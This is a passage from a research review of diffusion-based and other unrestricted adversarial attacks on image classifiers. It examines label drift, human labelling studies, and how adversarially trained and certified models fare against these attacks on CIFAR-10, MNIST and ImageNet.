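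The example assumes that every drifted image clearly shows another class, that drift is equally common for both classifiers, and that nothing steers the generator. A real attack steers each image toward a wrong answer. This can raise both d and e, and we can't tell from the formula which rises more.

Kindermans and Staats could observe drift directly on their curves, where larger changes to the latent code flipped the true label more often. Beyond a certain size of change, the classifier's accuracy on the recalculated labels rose again because many of the altered curves had become easier to classify. Under the original labels, each flipped curve that the network classified correctly would have counted as a successful attack.

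Some developers of attacks make the same complaint. In *VENOM*, Kuurila-Zhang, Chen and Zhao (2025) present an attack of the same name that generates an image from a text prompt while steering it toward a wrong class. They compared it with three other diffusion attacks and called the high success rates of those attacks misleading. They judged that two of them, SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser, produced invalid images in nearly half of cases. They relied on their own inspection of these competing methods, without a human label check, but they also wrote that a fair evaluation would require people to remove the corrupted images.

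Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also report a baseline with no attack. When they used all 1,000 ImageNet labels as prompts, a standard ResNet-50 assigned only 40 percent of the images to the intended class. Dropping ambiguous labels such as "drake" and "black widow" left 466 labels and raised the figure to 72 percent. The other 28 percent would count as errors even without an attack. The filter is also questionable, because they dropped a label when ResNet-50, the network they went on to attack, misclassified the image generated from it. VENOM's images fooled a different network, Inception-v3, 50.39 percent of the time. If Inception-v3 also gets about 28 percent wrong without an attack, the attack accounts for less than half of that success rate.

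A human label check, like the one by Song and colleagues, can exclude images whose class has changed, so the objection applies most strongly to papers that skip this check. *SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a method for human evaluation of unrestricted examples, found that many papers do not evaluate image quality and that others use only automatic scores. It focuses mainly on whether people notice the manipulation, so a paper could meet its standard without having checked the labels.

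Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction*, correct for the baseline automatically. For every adversarial image, the generator also makes a similar image without the attack, its twin. Their relative success rate is

(attacks that succeed and whose twin the classifier gets right) / (all twins the classifier gets right).

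This excludes images that the classifier would have got wrong anyway. It can't exclude drift that the attack itself causes, so Hu and colleagues also measure how closely each image resembles its twin.

They also tried broader labels, because they think an attack shouldn't count as successful when the classifier confuses a great white shark with a tiger shark. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the broader labels lowered the relative success rate of their own attack from 62.0 to 47.9 percent and that of SD-NAE from 47.4 to 31.8 percent. VENOM's rate stayed at about 35 percent. The prompts also changed, so the broader labels may not explain the whole drop.

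### Success rates from different papers are hard to compare

A norm limit gives researchers a common scale. Without one, each team decides how strongly to steer the generator, how often to retry, which classes to include and which classifiers to test. According to Carlini and colleagues, comparing two defenses is meaningful only under the same threat model.

In their checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report more than a success rate. Researchers should adapt the attack to the defense and run it until doubling the number of steps no longer helps. They should plot success against the size of the change and check that the attack succeeds more often than random changes of the same size. If they use several attacks, they should count the defense as failing on an image when any of them succeeds, so that a weak attack doesn't make the defense look stronger than it is. They should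 also publish their settings, code and trained models. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could still pass every item on the list.

The published results for AdvDiff, which steers diffusion sampling toward a wrong class, show how much such choices matter. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both ran it with Stable Diffusion as the generator and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report a success rate of 60.65 percent against Inception-v3, while Hu and colleagues report an average of 4.9 percent across their victim models. Hu and colleagues used a different measure of success and a different set of classes. They may also have run a weaker attack, since their AdvDiff images were nearly identical to counterparts generated without the attack, with a similarity of 0.939, where 1 means identical. With three other surrogate setups, the similarity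 was 0.761, 0.430 and 0.312, and the success rate was 27.5, 30.3 and 44.4 percent. The success rate rose as the similarity fell, although the change of surrogate may explain part of the increase.

The attacker's goal also affects the success rate. When Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used VENOM to edit photographs, the attack succeeded against Inception-v3 45.8 percent of the time when it aimed for a chosen wrong class and 71.0 percent when any wrong class counted.

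A 100 percent success rate can hide differences in image quality and in the number of steps an attack needs. *Defensive Adversarial CAPTCHA* (2025) describes adversarial images for the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. The attack succeeded every time, whether the prompt was a single class name or a full sentence, but single-word prompts required more steps and led to incorrect or unrealistic images.

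Researchers can also set a limit for generated images. Hu and colleagues cap the L2 distance between the image under attack and its twin while the generator produces both. In one set of tests, raising the cap from 2 to 4 increased the relative success rate from 52.3 to 75.9 percent. Results at a series of caps give the kind of curve that Carlini and colleagues ask for. But Hu and colleagues found it difficult to match the distortion in the other attacks, so the cap does not yet make different methods comparable.

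Brown and colleagues planned a contest that would instead limit each team to ten attack images a day. All teams would have attacked the same classifiers and faced the same judges, so nobody would have needed to compare success rates from different papers.

### Where the two positions part

The two sides disagree on five points:

- How hardened models compare with undefended ones. Errors on generated images show that hardening has failed to help only if undefended models do at least as well against the same attack.
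- Whether the labels hold. The case against norm-bounded robustness needs people to see the intended class in the images that fool a classifier, and skeptics suspect drift wherever nobody has checked.
- What certificates promise. Both sides accept the guarantee within its stated distance, but they disagree about what an error outside that distance says about the certified model.
- What transfer means. An image that fools several architectures may exploit a weakness they share. It may also be ambiguous, or show another class that all of them identify correctly.
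- Whether defenses can be extended. If training on generated images also protects against new generators and new attacks, the weakness lies largely in what classifiers have been trained on. If it protects only against the attack used in training, the problem is much harder.

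## How adversarially trained models fare against diffusion attacks

Unlike Song and colleagues, Kollovieh and colleagues attacked both adversarially trained and undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers. Their diffusion attack, ScoreAG, reduced the robust accuracy of the undefended classifiers to 0 percent, while the adversarially trained ones kept between 38 and 48 percent.

### How ScoreAG edits a photograph

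ScoreAG can also generate images from scratch, but Kollovieh and colleagues tested adversarially trained models only with its editing mode. In this mode, the attacker has a photograph x* of class y and wants the classifier f to output a wrong class ỹ. DiffAttack changes only the last few denoising steps, whereas ScoreAG starts from pure noise and steers the whole process, which gives it more room to change the image's content.

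At each step, a diffusion model uses the score, which is the gradient of the log-probability of the noisy image. The score points toward more probable images. Kollovieh and colleagues use a network that takes the class y as an input, so its score points toward more probable images of that class. ScoreAG adds two guidance terms to it:

∇ log p(xₜ | y) + s_x · ∇ log p(x* | xₜ) + s_y · ∇ log p(f(x₀) = ỹ | xₜ)

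Here xₜ is the partially denoised image at noise level t, and x₀ is the final image. The first term keeps the image plausible as a member of class y, the second pulls it toward the original photograph, and the third pulls it toward the wrong label. The attacker sets the strengths of the second and third terms with the scales s_x and s_y.

Both pulls depend on a finished image that doesn't exist yet, so ScoreAG estimates it in a single step:

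x̂₀ = xₜ − t · dxₜ/dt

The derivative dxₜ/dt describes how the image changes at the current noise level. The formula extends that change in a straight line to zero noise, which gives the estimate x̂₀. The second term then becomes the gradient of −½‖x* − x̂₀‖², which penalizes squared distance from the photograph. The third becomes the gradient of the log-probability that f assigns to ỹ for x̂₀. ScoreAG makes a new estimate and recomputes both gradients after each cleaning step.

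This involves two approximations. Strictly, the third term should average over all the different pictures that a half-finished image could still become. Treating the two pulls as separate terms also assumes that the original photograph and the wrong class are independent once xₜ is known. Neither approximation can inflate the success rate, because success is judged by the classifier's prediction on the finished image.

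ScoreAG favors images close to the original photograph but sets no fixed limit on the distance. In one ImageNet example, it removed a small fish from a picture of a tiger shark, and the classifier's prediction changed to hammerhead. Some pixel values changed by 188/255, and the L2 norm of the change was 18.47, but the picture still shows a shark in open water.

### What hardened CIFAR-10 models keep

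Kollovieh and colleagues tested six adversarially trained models published in 2023 by Jiequan Cui, Zekai Wang, ShengYun Peng and their respective colleagues. Four were trained against L-infinity changes and two against L2 changes. The table gives the models' accuracy without an attack, under APGDT and under ScoreAG. APGDT is a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size and targets particular wrong classes. Its changes stayed within the limit for each model's norm, 8/255 for L-infinity or 0.5 for L2.

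| Model | Norm used in training | No attack | APGDT | ScoreAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui, smaller network | L-infinity | 92.2% | 68.4% | 47.7% |
| Wang, smaller network | L-infinity | 92.4% | 68.0% | 45.3% |
| Wang, larger network | L-infinity | 93.3% | 71.4% | 41.5% |
| Peng, larger network | L-infinity | 93.3% | 71.8% | 38.9% |
| Wang, smaller network | L2 | 95.2% | 83.9% | 38.5% |
| Wang, larger network | L2 | 95.5% | 85.3% | 41.4% |

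Critics of norm-bounded robustness could cite the last two columns as evidence. ScoreAG lowered the accuracy of the L-infinity models by between 21 and 33 points more than APGDT did, and that of the L2 models by about 44 or 45 points more. The norm-bounded score was also a poor guide to which model would do best against ScoreAG. Among the four L-infinity models, the two with the highest accuracy under APGDT had the lowest under ScoreAG, and the one with the highest published score did worst. However, four models are too few to establish a pattern, and those two are also the larger networks.

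ScoreAG reduced the accuracy of an undefended network with the same architecture as the smaller models to 0 percent, as did APGDT within the 8/255 limit. Training on small changes therefore carried over, at least in part, to edits that the adversarially trained models had never seen.

The undefended and hardened models did not face quite the same attack. When an attempt on an undefended model failed, Kollovieh and colleagues raised s_y and tried again. They attacked the hardened models only at fixed scales, s_x = 48 and s_y = 80, so retries would probably have lowered the 38 to 48 percent. But the retries do not explain the difference between the two groups. In a separate test with s_x fixed at 48, the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier kept only 0.22 percent at s_y = 64 and 0.10 percent at s_y = 96, values on either side of the s_y used against the hardened models.

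Some of the hardened models' errors may also be due to label drift, where an edit changes the class that people see in the image. In the human label check, most people still saw the original class in 94 percent of the edited photographs. However, Kollovieh and colleagues made those photographs at other scales and against an undefended classifier, so the figure may not apply here.

### How far the images move

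If ScoreAG changes images by much more than the limit the models were trained for, its success may only reflect the larger change. Kollovieh and colleagues report that the edited images in their human study had an average L2 distance of 0.68 from the originals, with a spread of 0.24. This average is 36 percent above the usual limit of 0.5. They report using scales of s_x = 16 and s_y = 48 for these images, but their table of settings lists a median distance of 1.12 for the same scales, more than twice the limit.

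These figures are inconsistent. In any set of numbers, the mean and the median lie within one standard deviation of each other, but here they are 0.44 apart and the standard deviation is 0.24. The human study used only 50 images, while the table covers a larger test, but a random sample would rarely differ this much. Perhaps the study used s_x = 32, for which the table gives a median of 0.65, or perhaps one of the two distances is wrong.

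Neither figure applies directly to the hardened models, for which Kollovieh and colleagues report no distances. On the undefended classifier, the settings closest to those used on the hardened models gave median distances of 0.50 and 0.51, so about half the images fell within the usual L2 limit of 0.5. The share must be smaller among the images that fooled the L2-trained models. On the smaller of these models, APGDT found errors within the limit on 16 percent of images, including those the model gets wrong without an attack, while ScoreAG produced errors on 62 percent. Unless APGDT missed many images it could have turned into errors, about three quarters of ScoreAG's successes lay beyond the limit. The same scales can produce different distances because the third term depends on the classifier's gradient, which varies from model to model.

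A direct test would let APGDT change each image by the same distance as ScoreAG, then compare the classifier's error rates under the two attacks. Kollovieh and colleagues matched the distances only for individual pictures. On the tiger shark, norm-bounded attacks of the same size left obvious noise or destroyed the content. So ScoreAG makes better-looking images at that distance, but one photograph isn't enough to tell how much more often it would fool the classifier.

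APGDT with a limit of 0.5 lowers the smaller L2-trained model's accuracy by about 11 points. If accuracy kept falling at that rate, it would be roughly 70 percent at a limit of 1.12, and APGDT would need a limit of about 2.5 to match ScoreAG's 38.5 percent. Accuracy may well fall faster at greater distances, so the limit needed could be much lower. A somewhat larger norm limit could therefore explain part of ScoreAG's advantage, and possibly all of it if the images moved farther than the reported distances suggest.

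The L-infinity models' 8/255 limit allows L2 norms of up to 1.74, so these models had trained on changes with larger L2 norms than 0.68 or 1.12. If ScoreAG's images stayed in that range, they were harder because of how the change was distributed, with larger shifts in a few places than the 8/255 limit per pixel allows. A larger L2 limit would cover such images, but a slightly larger L-infinity limit might not.

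### Larger photographs

On ImageNet, much less of the protection remained. Kollovieh and colleagues attacked two hardened classifiers, one trained by Hadi Salman and colleagues and the other by Peng and colleagues, on a commonly used set of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose hardened models because most attacks had already reduced the accuracy of ordinary ones to 0 percent. The table shows the remaining accuracy of the two classifiers.

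| Attack | Salman and colleagues' model | Peng and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|
| APGDT, L-infinity limit 4/255 | 46.5% | 59.1% |
| PPGD, limited perceptual distance | 5.9% | 18.5% |
| LPA, limited perceptual distance | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| DiffAttack | 6.0% | 8.5% |
| ACA | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| ScoreAG | 2.5% | 4.1% |

ACA (Adversarial Content Attack) searches Stable Diffusion's latent code. PPGD and LPA use no image generator. Cassidy Laidlaw, Sahil Singla and Soheil Feizi introduced them in 2020 in work on defenses against unseen attacks. Both replace the Lp norm with a perceptual distance, which measures how much an image's features change inside a neural network. LPA was more effective against Salman and colleagues' model than any diffusion attack, and it took about one second per image, compared with 79 seconds for ScoreAG. These classifiers therefore fail against several kinds of change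 that their training did not cover, and an attacker can exploit this without a diffusion model.

Part of the contrast with CIFAR-10 may come from the settings. On the hardened CIFAR-10 models, the pull toward the wrong class had a scale of 80 and the pull toward the photograph a scale of 48, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. On ImageNet the scales were 8 and 0.5, a ratio of 16 to 1. The ratios are not strictly comparable, because the ImageNet generator works on a compressed version of the picture, which also makes the original harder to reproduce exactly. But the attacker clearly had a good deal of freedom to change the image. Kollovieh and colleagues observe that ACA in particular made major changes, and they did not ask people to label the ImageNet results. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore be label drift, meaning that the image no longer shows its original class.

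### A hardened model and 346 raters

In *SCOOTER*, Dren Fazlija and colleagues ran a larger study of one hardened ImageNet model, a ResNet-50 also from Salman and colleagues, trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. It was the most robust ResNet-50 for that limit on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers. Fazlija and colleagues attacked it with three diffusion methods and three recoloring methods, each starting from the same 2,966 photographs. The model had classified them all correctly, so the success rate includes only new errors.

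People recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific then judged whether the images looked altered. Participants first had to pass a color blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 real photographs and 50 successful attack images on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with six attention checks mixed in. In all, 346 people completed the task, between 50 and 74 for each attack.

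| Attack | Type | Success rate | Average rating, attack images | Average rating, real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | recoloring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |
| DiffAttack | diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 |
| ACA | diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 |
| cAdv | recoloring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| SemanticAdv | recoloring | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
| AdvPP | diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 |

NCF recolors whole regions of a picture using realistic colors from other photographs. It fooled the model twice as often as the best diffusion attack, but raters spotted its images more easily than those from any other attack. AdvPP sharpens edges and slightly deforms the background. Its images were the hardest to spot but rarely fooled the model. Raters became less sure about real photographs when these were mixed with images from AdvPP or ACA.

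Fazlija and colleagues used an equivalence test to decide whether each attack's images pass as unmodified. The test assumes that the average ratings of real and altered images differ by more than a chosen margin, and an attack passes only if the ratings are close enough to rule that out. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because two averages may differ even when it finds no difference. The researchers set the margin at 0.2 points because the average rating of real photographs varied by about that much between simulated groups of 50 raters. All six attacks failed. Even for AdvPP, the average ratings of real and altered images were 1.1 points apart, more than five times the margin.

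An image can fail this test and still show its original class. A photograph of a lizard with implausible red patches looks edited but still shows a lizard, so it counts as an unrestricted adversarial example under Song and colleagues' definition. The ratings matter more for an attacker who needs to go unnoticed. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that the hardened model may have forced the attacks to make more conspicuous changes than earlier papers had shown. If so, norm-bounded training makes even successful attacks easier for people to notice. They did not test this by collecting ratings for images made against an undefended model.

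Their results are also evidence against judging image quality by automatic scores alone, as some papers do. A combined ranking from eight such scores put NCF's images first and ACA's last, almost the reverse of the human raters' judgments.

### Why the success rates differ so much

DiffAttack fooled Salman and colleagues' ResNet-50 on 45 percent of images in Fazlija and colleagues' study. In tests by Kollovieh and colleagues, it left a wider version of that network, also from Salman and colleagues, with 6 percent accuracy. The wider model's errors on unattacked images explain little of this gap, because it was still 85.3 percent accurate under an attack that changes a single pixel.

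The choice of photographs probably explains more. Fazlija and colleagues selected easy pictures so that attacks would not succeed merely because a picture was hard to classify. They excluded photographs with more than one ImageNet object, looked for the five in each class that the hardened model classified correctly with the highest confidence, and kept about three per class after removing pictures with watermarks, filters or other visible alterations. These are likely to be the hardest images to attack.

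*Opportunistic Target Selection* (2026) suggests that this matters especially for hardened models. It reports query attacks on the same ResNet-50, using 50 images and no image generator. For most images, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or ran out of queries. Only nine or ten images lay in between, whereas difficulty varied more widely on an ordinary ResNet-50. If diffusion attacks produce the same split, they will fail on most images in a test of confidently classified images, but succeed almost immediately on many in a test of ordinary images. Neither success rate would then describe the model in general. The evidence for the split supports this explanation but doesn't settle it, because it comes from pixel changes on a small sample.

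### Hardened and undefended models side by side

Chen, Cheng and colleagues made the most direct ImageNet comparison in November 2026, testing eleven undefended classifiers and four adversarially trained ones on the same 1,000 photographs. The first five attacks in the table rely on transfer, and each figure is an average over several surrogates. APA-SG and APA-GC are two versions of one diffusion attack. The last two rows show the team's own attack, which queries the target classifier up to 360 or 720 times per photograph.

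| Attack | Average accuracy, undefended models | Average accuracy, hardened models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 83.2% |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 43.9% |
| ACA | 38.6% | 35.4% |
| APA-SG | 28.0% | 26.0% |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 16.5% |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Direct search, up to 360 queries | 21.3% | 15.5% |
| Direct search, up to 720 queries | 12.1% | 9.6% |

Hardening made almost no difference. The hardened models were ahead by 4.5 points under DiffAttack, roughly level under NatADiff, and slightly worse in every other row. They were also less accurate without an attack. Both groups kept about 31 percent of their unattacked accuracy under APA-SG and about 20 percent under APA-GC.

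This is strong evidence about these four models, but weaker evidence about adversarial training in general. All four are older Inception-family networks adversarially trained with one-step attacks, which gives much weaker protection than training with PGD. None is a leader on RobustBench. The ResNet-50 in Fazlija and colleagues' study resisted transfer attacks far better. An attack that used only other networks as surrogates, with no diffusion model, fooled it on 3.6 percent of the study's easy images. Label drift could also narrow the gap between the two groups, since drifted images can count as errors for both.

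### Distortions that the models never trained on

If norm-bounded training gives some general protection, it should also help against unfamiliar attacks that don't use an image generator. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, using 48 models trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Six of their attacks were meant to be unfamiliar to a defender who had prepared only for L-infinity or L2 changes. Three of these used simulated fog, simulated snow and warping, and the attacker optimized the details of each distortion to mislead the classifier.

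For each attack, Kang and colleagues added up a model's accuracy at six strengths and divided the total by the best accuracy that models trained on that attack had reached. A score of 100 means a model does as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance. They then averaged the scores over the six attacks. An undefended ResNet-50 scored 14.0. The best L-infinity training raised this to 42.3, and the best L2 training to 50.7.

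Kang and colleagues concluded that existing defenses provide "little robustness to unforeseen attacks". A score of 50.7 is only about half of what a prepared defender could achieve, but it is more than three times the undefended score. The L2-trained models did substantially better than the undefended model against every unfamiliar attack except fog, although the best of them classified 76.8 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 86.7 percent for the undefended model.

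Larger norm limits in training helped only up to a point. When Kang and colleagues raised the L-infinity limit from 4/255 to 16/255, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 to 89.1, but the average for unfamiliar attacks fell from 42.3 to 37.5. Training against L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as L2 training and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

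AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of ordinary image alterations, gave some protection without any adversarial training. It raised another ResNet-50's score on the unfamiliar attacks from 13.2 to 23.2, still well short of the best L2-trained model. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose slightly, from 94.2 to 95.1 percent.

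## Whether people still see the intended class

Hardened classifiers' loss of accuracy under diffusion attacks shows a weakness only if people still see the intended class in the attacked images. Few researchers have asked people to name the class they see. Kollovieh and colleagues did so for their attack, ScoreAG, and found that 70 to 94 percent of the images kept their class, depending on how the team had made and selected them.

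### ScoreAG's label check

Kollovieh and colleagues recruited 60 people through Prolific to label 200 CIFAR-10 images in four groups of 50. Participants chose one of the ten classes or "Other / I don't know", and the answer with the most votes counted as the human label. They saw the attacked images before the clean ones, so they could not use a clean photograph to work out the intended class of its edited version.

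| Images | Classifier gave the intended class | People gave the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 98% | 100% |
| Generated from scratch, no attack | 94% | 94% |
| Photographs edited by ScoreAG | 2% | 94% |
| Generated from scratch with guidance, classifier errors only | 0% | 70% |

For the last group, Kollovieh and colleagues guided the generator toward a wrong class and discarded every image that the classifier got right.

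A corrected success rate counts only images that the classifier gets wrong and in which people still see the intended class. The classifier got 49 of ScoreAG's 50 edited photographs wrong, and people recognized 47. Either 46 or 47 photographs meet both conditions, so the corrected rate is 92 or 94 percent, compared with 98 percent before correction.

Of the 50 images made from scratch, 35 (70 percent) meet both conditions. All 50 fooled the classifier, so the success rate per generated image is 70 percent multiplied by the share of guided images that fool it. If half of them did, that rate would be 35 percent.

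Sixty votes per image make each label fairly reliable, but the small number of images leaves wide 95 percent confidence intervals, about 84 to 98 percent for the edited photographs and 56 to 81 percent for the guided images. The figures also apply only to the attack strengths in the study. Kollovieh and colleagues used a guidance scale of 0.125 for the images made from scratch. At a scale of 1.0 they saw a noticeable decline in quality, so people would probably recognize the intended class in fewer of those images.

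### Why fewer of the guided images kept their class

People missed the intended class in 3 of the 50 unguided images and 15 of the 50 guided ones. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 studies of this size. Guidance may have changed what some images show, but the groups also differ because the filter kept only guided images that the classifier got wrong.

The filter alone can lower the human label rate, because images that no longer show their intended class can pass it as classifier errors. Even if guidance changed no labels, about 6 percent of the guided images would fail to show their class, as in the unguided group, and nearly all of them could pass the filter. If a fifth of all guided images fooled the classifier, this 6 percent would make up 30 percent of the selected images, which matches the observed share. If half fooled it, the 6 percent would make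 up only 12 percent of the selected images, and guidance would have to account for the rest of the observed share.

Kollovieh and colleagues call the loss of accuracy at this guidance scale substantial, which suggests that more than a fifth of the images fooled the classifier. Guidance therefore probably changed some labels. But the 6 percent comes from only three images, and the true rate could be as high as 16 percent. At that rate, selection could explain the whole fall even if about half of the guided images fooled the classifier.

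The edited photographs largely avoid this problem. ScoreAG fooled the classifier on nearly all of them, so there was hardly any selection, and people had recognized every real photograph in the study.

### Which classifier the images fooled

Kollovieh and colleagues do not name the classifier when describing their human study, but it was almost certainly their default, a WideResNet with ordinary training. In a larger test at the same two scales as the edited photographs, that network was 0.10 percent accurate, which is consistent with one correct answer in 50. The hardened CIFAR-10 models were far more accurate, though they were tested at other scales.

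This leaves the labels unchecked for the images that fooled the adversarially trained and certified classifiers. An attacker may need to make larger changes to fool a classifier that resists small ones, and larger changes are more likely to alter the class people see.

Still, drift would have to be far more common than in the human study to explain ScoreAG's results. Among the hardened models, the smallest gap between ScoreAG and the norm-bounded attack APGDT was 21 points. If drift alone explained that gap, at least 21 percent of the edited photographs must have lost their class. The study found 6 percent, with an upper limit of about 16 percent. So most of the hardened models' errors are probably real, though only a label check on those images could confirm it.

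### Retraining the generator against a certified model

Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019) compared a hardened and an undefended classifier in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* and had people label the images that fooled each one. They changed the generator's weights so that it produced adversarial digits directly, whereas Song and colleagues kept their GAN fixed.

They started with a GAN that could already draw the requested digit and continued its training with an added loss. For an untargeted attack, the loss was

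f(x)ᵧ − max over c ≠ y of f(x)꜀

where x is the generated image, y the intended digit and f(x)꜀ the classifier's score for digit c. The loss becomes negative once some wrong digit has a higher score than y.

Training a GAN to fool a classifier conflicts with training it to draw realistic digits. When Dunn and colleagues trained a new GAN on both the adversarial loss and the ordinary GAN loss from the start, the two gradients came to point in nearly opposite directions. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict, but the adversarial loss still tended to dominate. Nearly all of the images then fooled the classifier, but they looked unrealistic, and Dunn and colleagues warned that their true labels might change. They applied the adversarial loss in only about one training step in ten and the ordinary GAN loss in the others. They also reduced the GAN's reward for making the classifier more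 confident in an error it had already made.

The main target was Kolter and Wong's certified MNIST network. Dunn and colleagues kept images that the network misclassified and recruited 100 judges on Mechanical Turk for each combination of intended digit and classifier output. An image counted as a success only if the judge saw the intended digit. Dunn and colleagues mixed in digits with known labels and set a minimum time for each answer to catch careless workers.

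For untargeted attacks, judges saw the intended digit 80 percent of the time when the target was the certified network and 90 percent of the time when it was a small undefended one. The images that fooled the certified network had thus lost their intended class twice as often, as expected if robustness forces larger changes. Certification may not be the cause, since there was only one network of each kind and their architectures differed. But even if this rate also doubled for ScoreAG's edited photographs, it would rise from 6 to 12 percent, well below the 21 percent needed to explain the smallest gap on CIFAR-10.

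Dunn and colleagues also tested the certified network with the original GAN, before any adversarial training of the generator. Far fewer of its images fooled the network. Among those that did, judges saw the intended digit only 66 percent of the time in the untargeted case and 58 percent in the targeted one, compared with 80 percent for both after retraining. A third or more of the apparent successes were therefore not real ones, even though this generator had not been trained to cause errors. This is direct evidence that selecting images that fool the network favors images that have drifted from the intended digit. Retraining made genuine errors more common, so images of the wrong digit made up a smaller share of the apparent successes.

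In two further experiments, Dunn and colleagues counted errors without checking whether the images still showed their intended class. In the first, they repeatedly trained a classifier on the generator's images and retrained the generator against it each time. After 30 rounds, the generator could still learn to fool the classifier. In the second, they retrained BigGAN, a large ImageNet generator, and within 40 training steps more than 99 percent of its images fooled an undefended ImageNet classifier. In the targeted version of that attack, an automatic quality score typically fell from 70 to 12, so some of the images may no longer show their intended class.

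### Label rates across studies

The table covers the attacks with human label checks discussed so far. "Errors" are images that the classifier had already misclassified.

| Study and classifier | Images shown to people | Question asked | Intended class seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, two certified MNIST models | 10,000 errors per model | Which digit, or N/A? Majority of 5 | 86.6% and 88.8% |
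| Song and colleagues, three adversarially trained models | 9,000 errors for each set of digits, 200 for faces | Which class, or N/A? Majority of 5 | 84.2% to 91.1% |
| Dunn and colleagues, certified MNIST model | Errors, retrained generator | Which digit? 100 judges per combination | 80% |
| Dunn and colleagues, certified MNIST model | Errors, original generator | Same | 66% |
| Dunn and colleagues, undefended MNIST model | Errors, retrained generator | Same | 90% |
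| Kollovieh and colleagues, undefended CIFAR-10 model | 50 edited photographs, 49 of them errors | Which class, or other? Most votes of 60 | 94% |
| Kollovieh and colleagues, undefended CIFAR-10 model | 50 errors, guided generation | Same | 70% |

In every row, people saw the intended class in most of the images, so drift alone does not explain the attacks' success. But between 6 and 34 percent of the images did drift, which is enough to change how two attacks or two defenses rank.

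Small differences between the rows mean little. Dunn and colleagues consider their 80 percent roughly comparable to the 88.8 percent that Song and colleagues reached against the same certified network. But Dunn and colleagues appear to have counted individual answers, while Song and colleagues took a majority vote of five workers, which removes many individual mistakes.

None of these rates measures whether the images look real. In a separate test, Dunn and colleagues asked workers to find the one generated image among ten. If it were indistinguishable from the rest, workers would miss it 90 percent of the time. They missed images from the original generator 53 percent of the time and those from the retrained one about 50 percent. The two sets looked about equally real, yet their label rates were 66 and 80 percent. The FID did not reflect drift either. Kollovieh and colleagues report that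 it stayed low at the guidance scale where 30 percent of the selected images did not show their class.

Researchers disagree on whether an unrestricted adversarial example has to look real. Dunn and colleagues accept any recognizable image, however unrealistic. *SCOOTER* is stricter and requires people to give the attacked image the same label as the original and to rate the two as about equally free of modification. Its raters judged only the second condition.

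### Why ImageNet labels are harder to check

All of these checks used ten classes or fewer. ImageNet has 1,000, and *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) calls it infeasible for untrained people to choose among them all. It instead collects a short list of candidate labels for each photograph and then asks people to pick one for each object.

Even with a short list, many photographs have no single right answer. For *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had people relabel about 25,000 of the 50,000 validation photographs. They left out photographs for which a set of models all agreed with the original label. About 29 percent of the relabeled photographs either contained several objects from ImageNet classes or belonged to a class with a near-duplicate. For example, ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".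 A monitor appears in 87 percent of the photographs labeled "desktop computer". For other photographs, such as those of similar animal species, the raters could not decide which label was right.

Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabeled the ImageNet validation set with trained annotators. They found that about 12 percent of the original labels are wrong, a third of the photographs have several valid labels, and 3.8 percent show no ImageNet class. One photograph labeled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, a North American snake that non-experts can barely distinguish from the viper. The researchers confirmed the species by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

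An attack on an ImageNet classifier can count as a success when it changes the label from "desktop computer" to "monitor", even if both are in the picture and both labels are valid. *SCOOTER* excludes such photographs for this reason. People may also be unable to judge the result of an attack. The ImageNet examples that Kollovieh and colleagues present include a golden retriever that the classifier takes for a cocker spaniel and a spider monkey that it takes for a gibbon. Many raters would not notice if an edit made the monkey slightly more like a gibbon. About 12 percent of the original labels are also wrong, so careful raters would disagree with many of them even on unedited photographs. An ImageNet label check therefore needs the same raters to label the originals too.

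Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, could make such checks cheaper, but they are not reliable enough to replace people. Volkov and colleagues cite a case study in which annotators re-examined difficult photographs where their answers differed from those of OpenAI's GPT-4o. They accepted its answer, or added it to their own, about half the time. *SCOOTER* tested GPT-4o only on whether images look modified, and the model consistently flagged the images from four of six attacks. A model used to check labels may also share weaknesses with the classifier under attack, and if the same image fools both, the check will report drift where people see none.

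### Hardened ImageNet classifiers and human choices

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) avoids the problem of similar classes by using only eight, including lion, race car and container ship. The researchers took four ImageNet classifiers, adversarially trained with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, and searched for images that two of them would classify differently. For each image, they gave two classifiers different target classes, then adjusted BigGAN's latent code and the mixture of the two classes in its input until each classifier assigned a high probability to its own target.

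Sixty people chose between the two target classes for 1,008 generated images, with ten judgments per image. Each classifier matched an individual's choice 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time, while the majority vote of the other participants matched it 85.0 to 86.8 percent.

The average agreement with people across the four classifiers has to be 50 percent. The two classifiers compared on each image always prefer opposite classes, so each human answer agrees with exactly one of them, and every classifier appears in the same number of images. The individual figures, all near 50 percent, still show that none of the four was closer to human judgment than the others. A classifier that labeled the images as people do would have matched their answers about 85 percent of the time, and the others would have fallen below 50 percent.

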